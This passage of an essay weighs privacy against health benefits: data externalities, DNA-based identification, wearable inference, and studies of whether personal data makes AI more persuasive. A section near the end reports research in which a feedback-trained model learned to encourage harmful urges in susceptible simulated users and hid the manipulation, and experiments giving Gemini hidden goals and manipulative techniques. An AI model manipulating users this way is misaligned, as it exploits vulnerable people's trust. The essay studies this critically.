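Patients have even less say when an institution makes the agreement. Broderick (2026), in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*, reports that healthcare organisations will be able to connect ChatGPT to patient records. OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' data unless they opt in, so ChatGPT will mostly use the records to answer doctors' questions. But if a hospital did opt in, its patients might never hear about it.

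Other agreements provide data for AI training from the start. For a study published in 2018, Google researchers trained models on the records of 216,221 adults from the hospitals of the University of Chicago and the University of California, San Francisco. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital or return soon after going home. The hospitals had removed names, but the records still included dates of treatment, and Chicago's also included doctors' notes. A former Chicago patient sued, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the dates with what it knew about their movements. The courts dismissed the case because he couldn't show that he had been harmed, and there was no evidence that Google had tried to identify anyone.

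In 2025, Epic, whose software many American hospitals use, described models trained on a much larger dataset of about 115 billion medical events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from 118 million patients. Like Foresight, the model that NHS England paused, they learn to predict what will happen next in a patient's history. The records, with direct identifiers removed, come from a database that Epic's customers can join. The hospital decides whether to contribute, so the size of the dataset is almost no evidence of how many patients were willing to share their records.

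Many of these 118 million patients might approve, since the purpose is medical, but we can't count them when measuring how readily people trade privacy for health.

### What the companies don't publish

OpenAI has not published how many people have connected a medical record. It does publish how many ask health questions, but asking about a sore throat discloses far less than connecting ten years of test results. Surveys can't yet provide the missing number, because most surveys about uploads were done before the July launch.

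Without that number, the percentages are hard to use. "More than 70% of Health users" could be a few thousand enthusiasts or several million ordinary patients, and the figure excludes people who distrusted the feature enough to stay away. OpenAI also hasn't said how many people later disconnect their records, how many have turned off training, or how many conversations that use medical records it has trained on since November. It could publish these totals without revealing anything about any patient. The number who disconnected after 19 November would be especially useful, because it would show what people do when a company changes the terms after they have shared their records.

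## How those who share expose those who do not

A woman who reveals that she inherited a gene variant that raises the risk of breast cancer also reveals that her sister has about a 50% chance of carrying it. Economists call what one person's data reveals about others a data externality. Where these externalities are large, a minority's willingness to share health data can matter more than the average willingness in a survey, because a company can learn about the people who refuse from those who accept.

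### Two sisters and one company

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how this exposure affects the price of data. Suppose a company wants to estimate a health trait, such as a tendency to high blood pressure, in two sisters, Anna and Beth. The company's initial uncertainty about each sister's trait, measured as variance, is 1. The correlation between the sisters' traits is 0.8, which is higher than it would be for real blood pressure but makes the effect easy to see. Each sister can share one signal, like a reading from a poor monitor, that equals her true trait plus random noise with a variance of 1.

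A sister's exposure is the fall in the company's uncertainty about her. It is 0 if the company learns nothing and 1 if it learns her trait exactly. With a correlation of ρ, Anna's exposure is:

| Who shares | Formula | Anna's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anna | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Only Beth | ρ²/2 | 0.32 |
| Both | 2/(4 − ρ²) | 0.60 |

Sharing her data adds 0.50 to Anna's own exposure if Beth keeps hers private, but only about 0.28 if Beth shares, because the company has already learned from Beth's signal much of what it would learn from Anna's.

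Suppose each sister would count complete exposure as a loss of €200. Anna would want at least €100 for her data if Beth refused to share, but only €55 if Beth shared. Anna would care about privacy equally in both cases, but Beth's sharing would leave her with less of it to protect.

This can lead to trades that make people worse off. Suppose the company would gain €100 from knowing either sister's trait exactly, half of what the sister would lose. It would not buy from one sister alone, since she would want €100 and her signal would be worth only €82 to it (€50 for what it reveals about her and €32 for what it reveals about her sister). But if it offers each sister €55 and both accept, it pays €110 for information worth €119 to it. Each sister loses €119 worth of privacy for €55, so she is €64 worse off. Refusing on her own wouldn't help, because she would still lose €64 worth of privacy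 through her sister's signal.

If both sisters refused, neither would lose anything, and €55 wouldn't tempt either to share alone at a cost of €100. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer people towards the outcome it prefers. That assumption is doubtful for two sisters who can phone each other, though reasonable for millions of strangers using the same app.

People also differ in how much they value privacy, and in the model, anyone who values her privacy less than the company values the information always sells. If Beth is such a person, Anna loses 0.32 of her privacy without anyone having to ask her, however strongly she objects. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between companies doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

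### What a low price shows

An economist who sees Anna accept €55, and assumes that her data exposed half of her trait, will conclude that she values complete privacy at €110, when the true figure is €200. The economists' rule holds only for the privacy that Anna had left, and an observer can't work out how much that was without knowing what other people have disclosed. Low asking prices in privacy experiments are therefore weak evidence that people care little about privacy, at least where the buyer could have guessed the answer anyway.

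The same arithmetic makes resignation look more sensible. Someone who says that refusing achieves little may be right about her situation, though refusing still gives some protection. Anna's refusal, for example, protects 0.28 of her trait.

People give some weight to what their data reveals about others, although the model assumes they give it none. Tim Friehe, Leonie Gerhards and Franziska Weber tested this in an online experiment in which people could sell their personal data. According to King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), participants wanted about €0.60 more on average when selling would cost another person an expected €2, so they gave that person's loss about 30% of its full weight. They asked for no more when the harm was certain than when it had a 50% chance of happening, which suggests that they were following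 a rule of thumb about not exposing others. But learning what a peer had disclosed made participants more willing to sell on average, the researchers report in *Keep them out of It!* (2025). People who share may therefore also encourage others to share.

An externality can also help the person it exposes. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models companies that use such inferences to set prices, and finds that some customers gain while others lose. An insurer that learned from Beth's data that Anna was probably healthy might offer her a cheaper policy, though Anna might still object to the insurer knowing.

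### The tyranny of the minority

A company can make such inferences without data from anyone's relatives. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, published in Communications of the ACM, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe how the American retailer Target estimated which of its customers were pregnant. A few customers had chosen to tell Target they were expecting by joining its baby shower registry. Target's analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's shopping, then looked for the same pattern among customers who had not joined the registry and had only bought groceries and toiletries.

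Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way people who share their data expose those who don't. They argue that a person's refusal protects her less as the people who agree to share become more representative of the whole population. Removing names doesn't help much, because a company that can estimate from a person's shopping whether she has an illness doesn't need to find her medical file.

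But the company still needs some information about the person who refuses. A shopper who paid in cash and never used a loyalty card would have given Target no purchase history to search. People can still protect themselves by withholding ordinary data as well as medical data, though few could keep that up.

Acemoglu and colleagues' general formula shows how small the willing minority can be. Suppose that any two people of Anna's age and background have a correlation of 0.3, and that n of them share while Anna refuses. Her exposure is then

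exposure = 0.09n / (2 + 0.3(n − 1))

If one person shares their data, the company's uncertainty about Anna's trait falls by 4.5%. It falls by 19% if 10 people share and by 28% if 100 do. Even if millions share, it never falls by more than 30%, because other people's data reveals only what she has in common with them. The first hundred people therefore account for nearly all of her exposure, and persuading the rest to refuse would hardly protect her.

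### Tracing people through their relatives

Relatives share enough DNA that one person's test can identify another who has never taken one. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, studied 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Most people couldn't name their third cousins, with whom they share a pair of great-great-grandparents.

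According to WHYY's *Study*, a database needs to cover only about 2% of a population to contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. For Americans of European descent, that is about 3 million people. This small share is enough because people have so many distant cousins. If someone has 200 relatives whom a test would recognise as third cousins or closer, and each has a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them is in it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%.

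Investigators then have to use the cousin to identify the person they are looking for. Genomes2People's *Millions of Americans Could Be Identified Using* (2018) explains how Erlich and colleagues expected them to narrow the list of candidates. Looking only within 100 miles excludes 57% of the candidates, and knowing the person's age to within five years excludes 91% of the rest. Knowing the person's sex then leaves 16 or 17 people, which implies an initial list of about 850.

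Police use this method to find suspects, but it also affects the privacy of health data. Erlich and colleagues showed that it could identify participants in a public DNA sequencing project. Even if a research dataset contains no names, a participant's cousin could make her identifiable by taking an ancestry test.

The databases have grown since 2018. GEDmatch, a public site where people upload results from any testing company, had about 1.2 million profiles then, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics* reports that it now has about 2 million. 23andMe's database alone was about five times the 3 million threshold when the company went bankrupt. But *Hiring qualified Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy (FIGG) practitioners* notes that only some databases allow police searches,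 each with its own rules for opting in or out. So how traceable someone is depends on who is searching as well as how many people have taken a test.

Finding a person's cousin is also much easier than finding the person. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* warns that a third-cousin match may leave more than 150 people to investigate and take over 100 hours of work. *FIGGsolver* (Wein and Sommers, 2026) describes an algorithm for choosing which branch of a family tree genealogists should research next. Genealogists have used it to solve real cases, though Wein and Sommers don't say how much time it saves. They also report that recent changes at Ancestry.com, a family history site, have made the work more cumbersome. Black and Hispanic people are typically harder to trace, because their matches are more distant and the historical records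 are sparser.

If investigators can't get any further with the family tree, US guidelines allow them to consider asking relatives who aren't suspects for a DNA sample (*National Technology Validation and Implementation Collaborative (NTVIC)*). So if a distant cousin joins a DNA database, someone who has avoided them all may have to decide whether to give the police a sample.

Relatives' DNA can also reveal someone's genetic variants, though some of the figures sound more alarming than they are. Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, inferred one sibling's variants from another's with 91.9% accuracy at places in the genome where the sibling whose DNA was known had two copies of the common version and the other version was fairly rare. If the rarer version makes up 10% of copies in the population, 81% of people have two common copies, so a guess would usually be right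 without a sibling's DNA. Knowing that a sibling has two common copies raises the chance only to about 90%.

### Illness from steps, pulse and sleep

Wearable data can be used to infer illness, much as Target used shopping data to infer pregnancy. Volunteers supply their readings and their diagnoses, and a model learns which readings go with which diagnoses. Anyone who has the model and another person's readings can then use it to predict that person's diagnosis.

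For *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk, Kamran and colleagues trained such a model at Apple on 2.5 billion hours of iPhone and Apple Watch data from 161,855 volunteers. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Combined with an earlier model of the watch's optical pulse readings, theirs scored 0.92 for pregnancy, 0.83 for diabetes and 0.76 for respiratory infection. The study shows that such inferences about customers who didn't volunteer are possible, though it doesn't suggest that Apple makes them.

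Many people would readily share their step counts, which reveal a good deal about their health. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, present a model that uses only step counts. They call it "privacy-preserving" because step counts contain less detail than raw sensor data. But it scored 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for stroke, and an average of 0.73 across 21 conditions. Part of this accuracy may come from detecting age, since older people tend to walk less and have more of these illnesses.

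A sleep study shows how much age and other basic facts can contribute to health predictions. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. From a single night, it predicted 130 of 1,041 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75, meaning it correctly ranked at least 75% of pairs of patients by risk. For death from any cause, its C-index was 0.84, but a simpler model using only age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index scored 0.79, just 0.05 lower. A watch worn by a healthy sleeper would probably reveal less than these recordings, which came from laboratory equipment that measures brain waves and breathing, and mostly from patients who had gone to a sleep clinic with a suspected problem.

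### Who volunteers

The people who supply this data are not a random sample. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released wearable data from a heart study run through an iPhone app. Of the study's 16,993 users, 11,894 (70%) had agreed to let qualified researchers anywhere use their data, even though they could have limited access to Stanford University. But 77% of participants were male, 82% were white, and half contributed eight days of data or less. Participants also reported their own illnesses, so a model trained on their answers can't learn about conditions they didn't know they had or didn't disclose.

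Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument is strongest when the people who share their data resemble those who don't. If women or people with a stigmatised illness don't share their data, a model's inferences about them will be wrong more often. Those errors give them some privacy, but an employer may still reject an applicant after wrongly inferring that she is ill.

The largest datasets are also private. Schuetz and colleagues say their dataset has only 2–3% as many hours of data as the one used for Apple's model. A few companies can therefore make inferences that outside researchers can't easily check.

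### A person's mood today

Harari's warning is mostly about passing emotions, which are harder to infer than lasting illnesses. Wu and colleagues' step-count model scored only 0.66 for depression. Some studies that use more data report much better results. The review *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes a model that used 18 days of Fitbit and phone data to predict patients' mood episodes over the next three days. It scored between 0.84 and 0.93 in 37 patients, and a later version scored between 0.95 and 0.98 in 135. But all of these patients had bipolar disorder, whose episodes can change sleep and activity dramatically, while an ordinary bad afternoon changes them much less.

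How accurately a model detects depression depends on what it has to tell apart. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, a meta-analysis, found that models correctly identified 89% of people with depression and 93% of people without it. For depressive episodes, where it could pool only three datasets, the figures were 86% and 65%. If 50 of 1,000 watch wearers are in an episode, the model will flag 43 of them and about 333 of the other 950, so only about 11% of those flagged are in an episode.

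Models can also perform well for the wrong reason. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* combined psychiatric outpatients with students, and its models relied heavily on differences between the two groups. A model that recognises a student's timetable may seem to detect good mental health, then fail on people with ordinary jobs.

An advertiser might still find it worthwhile to reach a group in which 11% are depressed rather than 5%. But it would need a person's own readings to follow her mood from day to day. Refusing to wear a tracker therefore protects her passing moods better than her lasting traits, which a company may be able to estimate from data on her relatives, her shopping and people like her.

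## Whether intimate data makes AI more manipulative

A company that infers someone is ill, pregnant or having a bad week has power over her only if it can change what she does. AI can change people's minds, and personal data may make it better at this. Intimate data may help more than her age or job title would. Researchers have run many experiments on AI persuasion, but fewer isolate what personal data adds, and hardly any use data as intimate as a heartbeat.

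Most of these experiments also count any change of opinion as persuasion, whether or not the model used hidden means or exploited a weakness. They can measure how much influence the data adds, but they usually can't show whether that influence is manipulative.

### How persuasive AI is without personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade its user of a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Models given no information about their users raised agreement by 8.5 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed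 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The models persuaded people mainly with facts or claims that looked like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that telling the model to provide information worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If an invented statistic changes someone's mind, that person was never given a real reason to evaluate, so a model can manipulate people without knowing anything about them.

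AI can also be more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 for conversations with human persuaders. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI also raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did.

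*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. Across 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations. However, the search ended in May 2025, and the studies ranged from short texts written by GPT-3 to long conversations with much better models. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't describe any particular system very well. Only one of the 12 comparisons gave the AI personal data, so the meta-analysis can't show whether such data makes AI more persuasive.

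### What personal data adds

That one comparison comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people hold short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to persuade the participant.

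They then compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side after the debate. The baseline is a human opponent with no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

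It is easy to misread the 81.2% as the effect of the data. It combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no data to six facts. To isolate the second change, we divide one set of odds by the other:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). Salvi and colleagues originally called this difference statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and they now advise caution about attributing the advantage to personalisation.

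With a p-value of 0.07, the study is no longer proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive, but the data may still have helped. The best estimate is still a large benefit, and with only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants and tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. They trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts about the person, such as age and political party. They also trained a second model to choose the reply it predicted would persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

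The effect is real but small, since a gain of 0.43 on a base of 8.5 is about 5%. If adding factual claims is what makes messages more persuasive, one or two more claims would help a model about as much as the user's profile does. A 5% gain would still be useful to someone who sends messages to millions of people, but it falls far short of Harari's fear that whoever holds the data could sell people any product or politician.

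The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the range that Salvi and colleagues report includes a benefit close to zero. Their design may also have made personal data more useful. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments, and a profile might help with that. One of the models in the larger study made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information, so it could include most of the arguments that might persuade anybody. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the length of the replies.

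The participants' tasks also differed. Salvi and colleagues required people to defend a side, and on average people became more attached to it, except when they faced a GPT-4 that had their personal data. People in the larger study discussed their own opinions. Personal data may help more when someone is defending a position to win a debate, though few people consult a chatbot to debate it.

Most other experiments had results similar to the larger study's. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had already found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader's characteristics were no more persuasive than untailored ones, however many characteristics it used. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 people texts on ten political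 questions. The texts GPT-4 had tailored to their profiles changed their opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a small model on persuasive arguments made a clear difference of 0.30 standard deviations. That model also received the profiles, so the training explains the improvement, not the data.

Personalisation can even make an assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a flood-protection budget for a fictional city. Experts recommended the budget, then an assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against them. For some participants, the assistant said it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and then did so. This made it less persuasive when its tone was neutral. A warm tone without personalisation also reduced persuasion, but the two together were more persuasive than either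 alone. In every version, most people who had approved the budget changed their decision after the conversation.

Yazan and colleagues also describe how the lack of a comparison group can mislead researchers. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant received personalised answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues added a group without personalisation and found no significant difference.

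The best evidence on the other side comes from four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants in total. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. Matz and Jacob Teeny have argued that tailoring to a characteristic works only if the person cares about it, so personality and moral values should work better than demographic facts. By the same reasoning, a medical record could be more useful for tailoring than any of the data in these experiments. For example, a 45-year-old woman may care far more about her mother's death from breast cancer at 45 than about her own age.

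### Advertisements and donations

People can change a political opinion in a survey without consequence, so experiments on what they buy or give are closer to Harari's claim. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues first tested advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. Among 400 participants, 51.1% preferred the AI's advertisements and 48.9% preferred those by human experts, which is effectively a tie. In a second experiment with 800 people, the AI's advertisements were not tailored to personality and instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people choose, and 59.1% preferred them.

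The two experiments don't show that personality data makes advertisements worse, because both compared AI with humans rather than tailored advertisements with untailored ones, and they used different kinds of advertisement. They do show that AI can beat human advertisers without a personality profile, at least when people choose which advertisement they like better and don't have to buy anything.

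*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) made the comparison properly and with real money. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between them or keep it. Humans wrote three of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic appeal, one written for someone of the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one written for a different sort of person.

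In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, while falsely personalised ones raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and falsely personalised ones 11.0%. Correct personalisation raised about a quarter of a cent more per appeal.

Even that gain is hard to credit to AI, because it combines human and AI appeals. For the second experiment, Caffier and colleagues reused the AI's appeals from the first, where personalisation had not helped, but recruited new human writers who addressed people like themselves. Participants in the second experiment rated the persuasiveness of the AI's personalised appeals at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic appeals at 4.94. The new human writers may have produced much of the improvement.

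All these experiments leave out one of the most valuable uses of personal data, deciding whom to approach. Researchers assign people to messages at random and measure whether tailored wording helps. But a company that sells sleeping tablets gains more from finding people who can't sleep than from rewording its advertisement for each of them. BetterHelp used data in this way when it gave Facebook a list of people who had shown an interest in therapy. Health data can therefore be useful to advertisers even if tailoring messages has only small effects.

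### A chatbot that reads the pulse

A person's pulse changes in response to a conversation, unlike their profile, which stays much the same throughout. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives such changing signals. This is very close to Harari's fear of a system that knows how people's bodies respond to what they read, except that the chatbot also made the arguments.

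The 24 participants, aged 18 to 40 and recruited through university channels, wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. They rated their agreement with 20 statements about topics such as education and social media, and picked four on which they had a clear view. Each then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite view in at most two sentences at a time.

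In two of the four conversations, the model received a summary of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting averages. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't see when the model was receiving this data. During the first two conversations, one with the data and one without, they didn't know the model could receive it. Before the third, the experimenter told them that the model would read their heart rate and pupils, but it did so in only one of the last two conversations.

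While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with the signals on and 2.33 with them off, a difference of 1.42 points (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the announcement, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could easily be chance.

People also shifted towards the chatbot's position more often with signals on, in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) compared with 12 of 46 (26%) with signals off. The average shift was 0.57 points larger on the seven-point scale. These figures cover conversations before and after the announcement, so they don't measure the effect of secret sensing alone. The announcement made no clear difference to how far opinions moved, even though people rated the chatbot as less persuasive afterwards. One participant who knew about the sensing said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

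If a company could reproduce this effect, its model would gain a much bigger advantage than any demographic profile has given one. But 24 people from one university's networks are far too few to establish such an advantage. The study's range for the extra shift in opinion runs from 0.06 points, which is close to zero, to 1.07. The study also used GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023. A current model might make better use of the signals, or it might argue so well without them that they add little.

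The order of the conversations may also have affected the ratings. Participants couldn't unlearn that the headset was reading them, so the conversations in which they didn't know always came first. By the third conversation, they may have been tired, or used to being contradicted by a chatbot. Ratings dropped suddenly at the announcement rather than gradually, which suggests that the announcement mattered. To confirm this, researchers would have to tell one randomly chosen group at the start and leave another uninformed until the end.

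The most serious limitation is that turning signals on changed two things at once. The model received the body data and also an instruction to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. With signals off, it received neither, so the instruction alone might have made it more persuasive.

Wei and colleagues separated the effects of the signals and the instruction in a small preliminary test. Four researchers looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted to emotion. They found them in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the signals, and 7.1% when it had neither. The model evidently needed some numbers to react to before it adapted visibly. The test did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone or whether the model had read the emotion correctly.

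The transcripts give another reason for doubt. With signals on, an average of 67.9% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% with signals off. The chatbot may have persuaded people by asserting more and asking less, which would work equally well without data on their pulse.

To find out whether a person's own signals matter, researchers would need a control with false ones. The model would receive the same instruction and equally realistic numbers, but from somebody else's conversation:

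| Version | Signals the model receives | Instruction to infer and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | No |
| B | Another person's | Yes |
| C | The participant's own | Yes |

Wei and colleagues compared A with C. The difference they found is the sum of two steps:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The difference in persuasiveness between A and B shows the effect of telling a model to read people and giving it something to react to. The difference between B and C shows what data from the person's own body adds, and only this second difference can support the claim that intimate data makes AI more persuasive. If B and C turned out to be equally persuasive, people would have little reason to fear that their pulse in particular helps a chatbot persuade them, though they would still have reason to object to one that pretends to read them.

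All three versions are necessary. In the first donation experiment, correct personalisation beat false personalisation only because the false kind put people off. False signals could similarly make a chatbot respond inappropriately, in which case C would beat B even if true signals didn't help.

Such a study would have to be much larger, but it would still be affordable. The original difference in ratings was about 0.79 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences. If a third of that difference came from the person's own signals, researchers would need about 115 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that part.

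### Learning whom to exploit

A system may also learn to exploit users' weaknesses without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, while the rest rewarded sensible advice.

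Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else good advice. It identified the susceptible users from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After such training, the models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes just made the manipulation subtler.

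The experiment is old, and its model was tiny by today's standards. It is still relevant because companies train models on what users like, and OpenAI's rules on rated replies don't rule this out. A medical record could also contain the kind of clue the model relied on, such as past treatment for addiction.

But Williams and colleagues built the weakness into their simulated users. The same label determined both a user's written background and how she rewarded the chatbot, so the model was certain to have a pattern to find. In real people, the link between what they disclose and what manipulation works on them is much weaker. Someone with a history of addiction may be especially alert to a chatbot that encourages her.

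The closest test with real people is Hackenburg and colleagues' third method, which trained a model to predict which reply would persuade a particular person. It added less than one point on average. That is reassuring about most people, but an average can hide a small group. If personalisation moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and did nothing to the other 98%, the average gain would be

0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points

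This is almost exactly the gain they found. There's no evidence that their small average arose this way, and the gain may well have been spread evenly. But a small average can't rule out the harm that Williams and colleagues describe. To rule it out, researchers would have to identify in advance the people they expect to be susceptible and report the results for them separately.

Later work has tested manipulation on real people, though not with their personal data. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour one of two investments. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false promises. A control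 group read cards with arguments for the same side.

Manipulation worked worst in the health experiments, where people chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then give up some of their bonus payment for a trial of their choice. The model with manipulative instructions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, but neither version of the model had a clear effect on whether people gave up money. Gemini's safety training may have held it back on health topics, and participants found it repetitive. The cards were also unusually persuasive in these experiments, which made them harder to beat.

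Using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably make the model more influential. In the political conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal, but the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. This counts somewhat against the idea that a system gains power by discovering what frightens someone, although the model had no record of each person's actual fears and was guessing at ones that might move anybody.

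Akbulut and colleagues did not study highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, which they leave to future work. So no one has yet directly tested in real users the risk that Williams and colleagues demonstrated in simulated users in 2024.

### Patients, long use and costly decisions

The models in these experiments received ages, jobs, hobbies, political opinions, personality traits and, in one case, a pulse reading, but never anyone's medical history. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a paper on how these chatbots shape medical information, warns against applying any effect size from political persuasion to health.

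The true effect on patients could be larger or smaller. Patients often have no settled opinion about a treatment. The people who decided on the fictional flood budget were in a similar position, and most of those who had agreed with the experts changed their decision after talking to an assistant. Patients are also frightened, and a model with their record could refer to the exact symptom that worries them. But many patients can ask a doctor before they act, whereas participants in an experiment have to decide on the spot.

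Long use is another gap. According to *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations, studies frequently measure opinions straight after a single exposure. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it many chances to renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Suppose that one conversation a month always adds E points, and that a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The total then levels off at

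E / (1 − r)

If each conversation has an effect of 8.5 points, as in the political experiments, and 40% of the effect lasts until the next conversation, the total would level off at about 14 points. The real total could be much lower, because people may tire of hearing the same case. By the same calculation, the gain from personalisation would rise only from 0.43 to about 0.7 points. Personal data would matter much more over months only if the system used them to learn what persuades a particular person, and a nine-minute conversation leaves little time for that.

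Long use may also change how people see the system. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which giving an AI access to past conversations had no effect on users' social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool. People who see it as a friend may follow its advice about a treatment more readily, or they may just enjoy its company.

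Researchers know least about decisions that require people to give something up. They have measured donations, including the quarter of a cent that personalisation added, and small sacrifices for an invented supplement. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which introduces a controlled shopping experiment, describes the effect of AI persuasion on real purchases as largely unexplored. Choices between treatments are even harder to study, since no ethics committee would let a chatbot talk patients out of medicine they need. But a committee might approve an experiment in which the chatbot favours one of two equally good options, such as a tablet or a patch with the same benefits and risks. If more patients chose the favoured option when the chatbot could read their records, access to the records would have increased its influence over a real medical decision.

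## Whether the health benefit can be had without the exposure

If access to people's records gives AI more influence over them, it matters whether they could get the medical benefit without exposing those records. Harari and the others who call the choice between privacy and health a false one think people often could. We can test that for each service by asking what personal information it needs, who has to see it, and for how long.

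### Sending questions to the records

Researchers have traditionally worked on a copy of the data. OpenSAFELY instead sends the researcher's code to the records. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford and its partners built it in 2020 to study COVID-19. Approved researchers can use it to analyse GP records from about 58 million people, according to NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley's *Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic*.

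Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether diabetes makes people likelier to die of COVID-19. OpenSAFELY describes the steps in its documentation:

1. She gets approval for the project.
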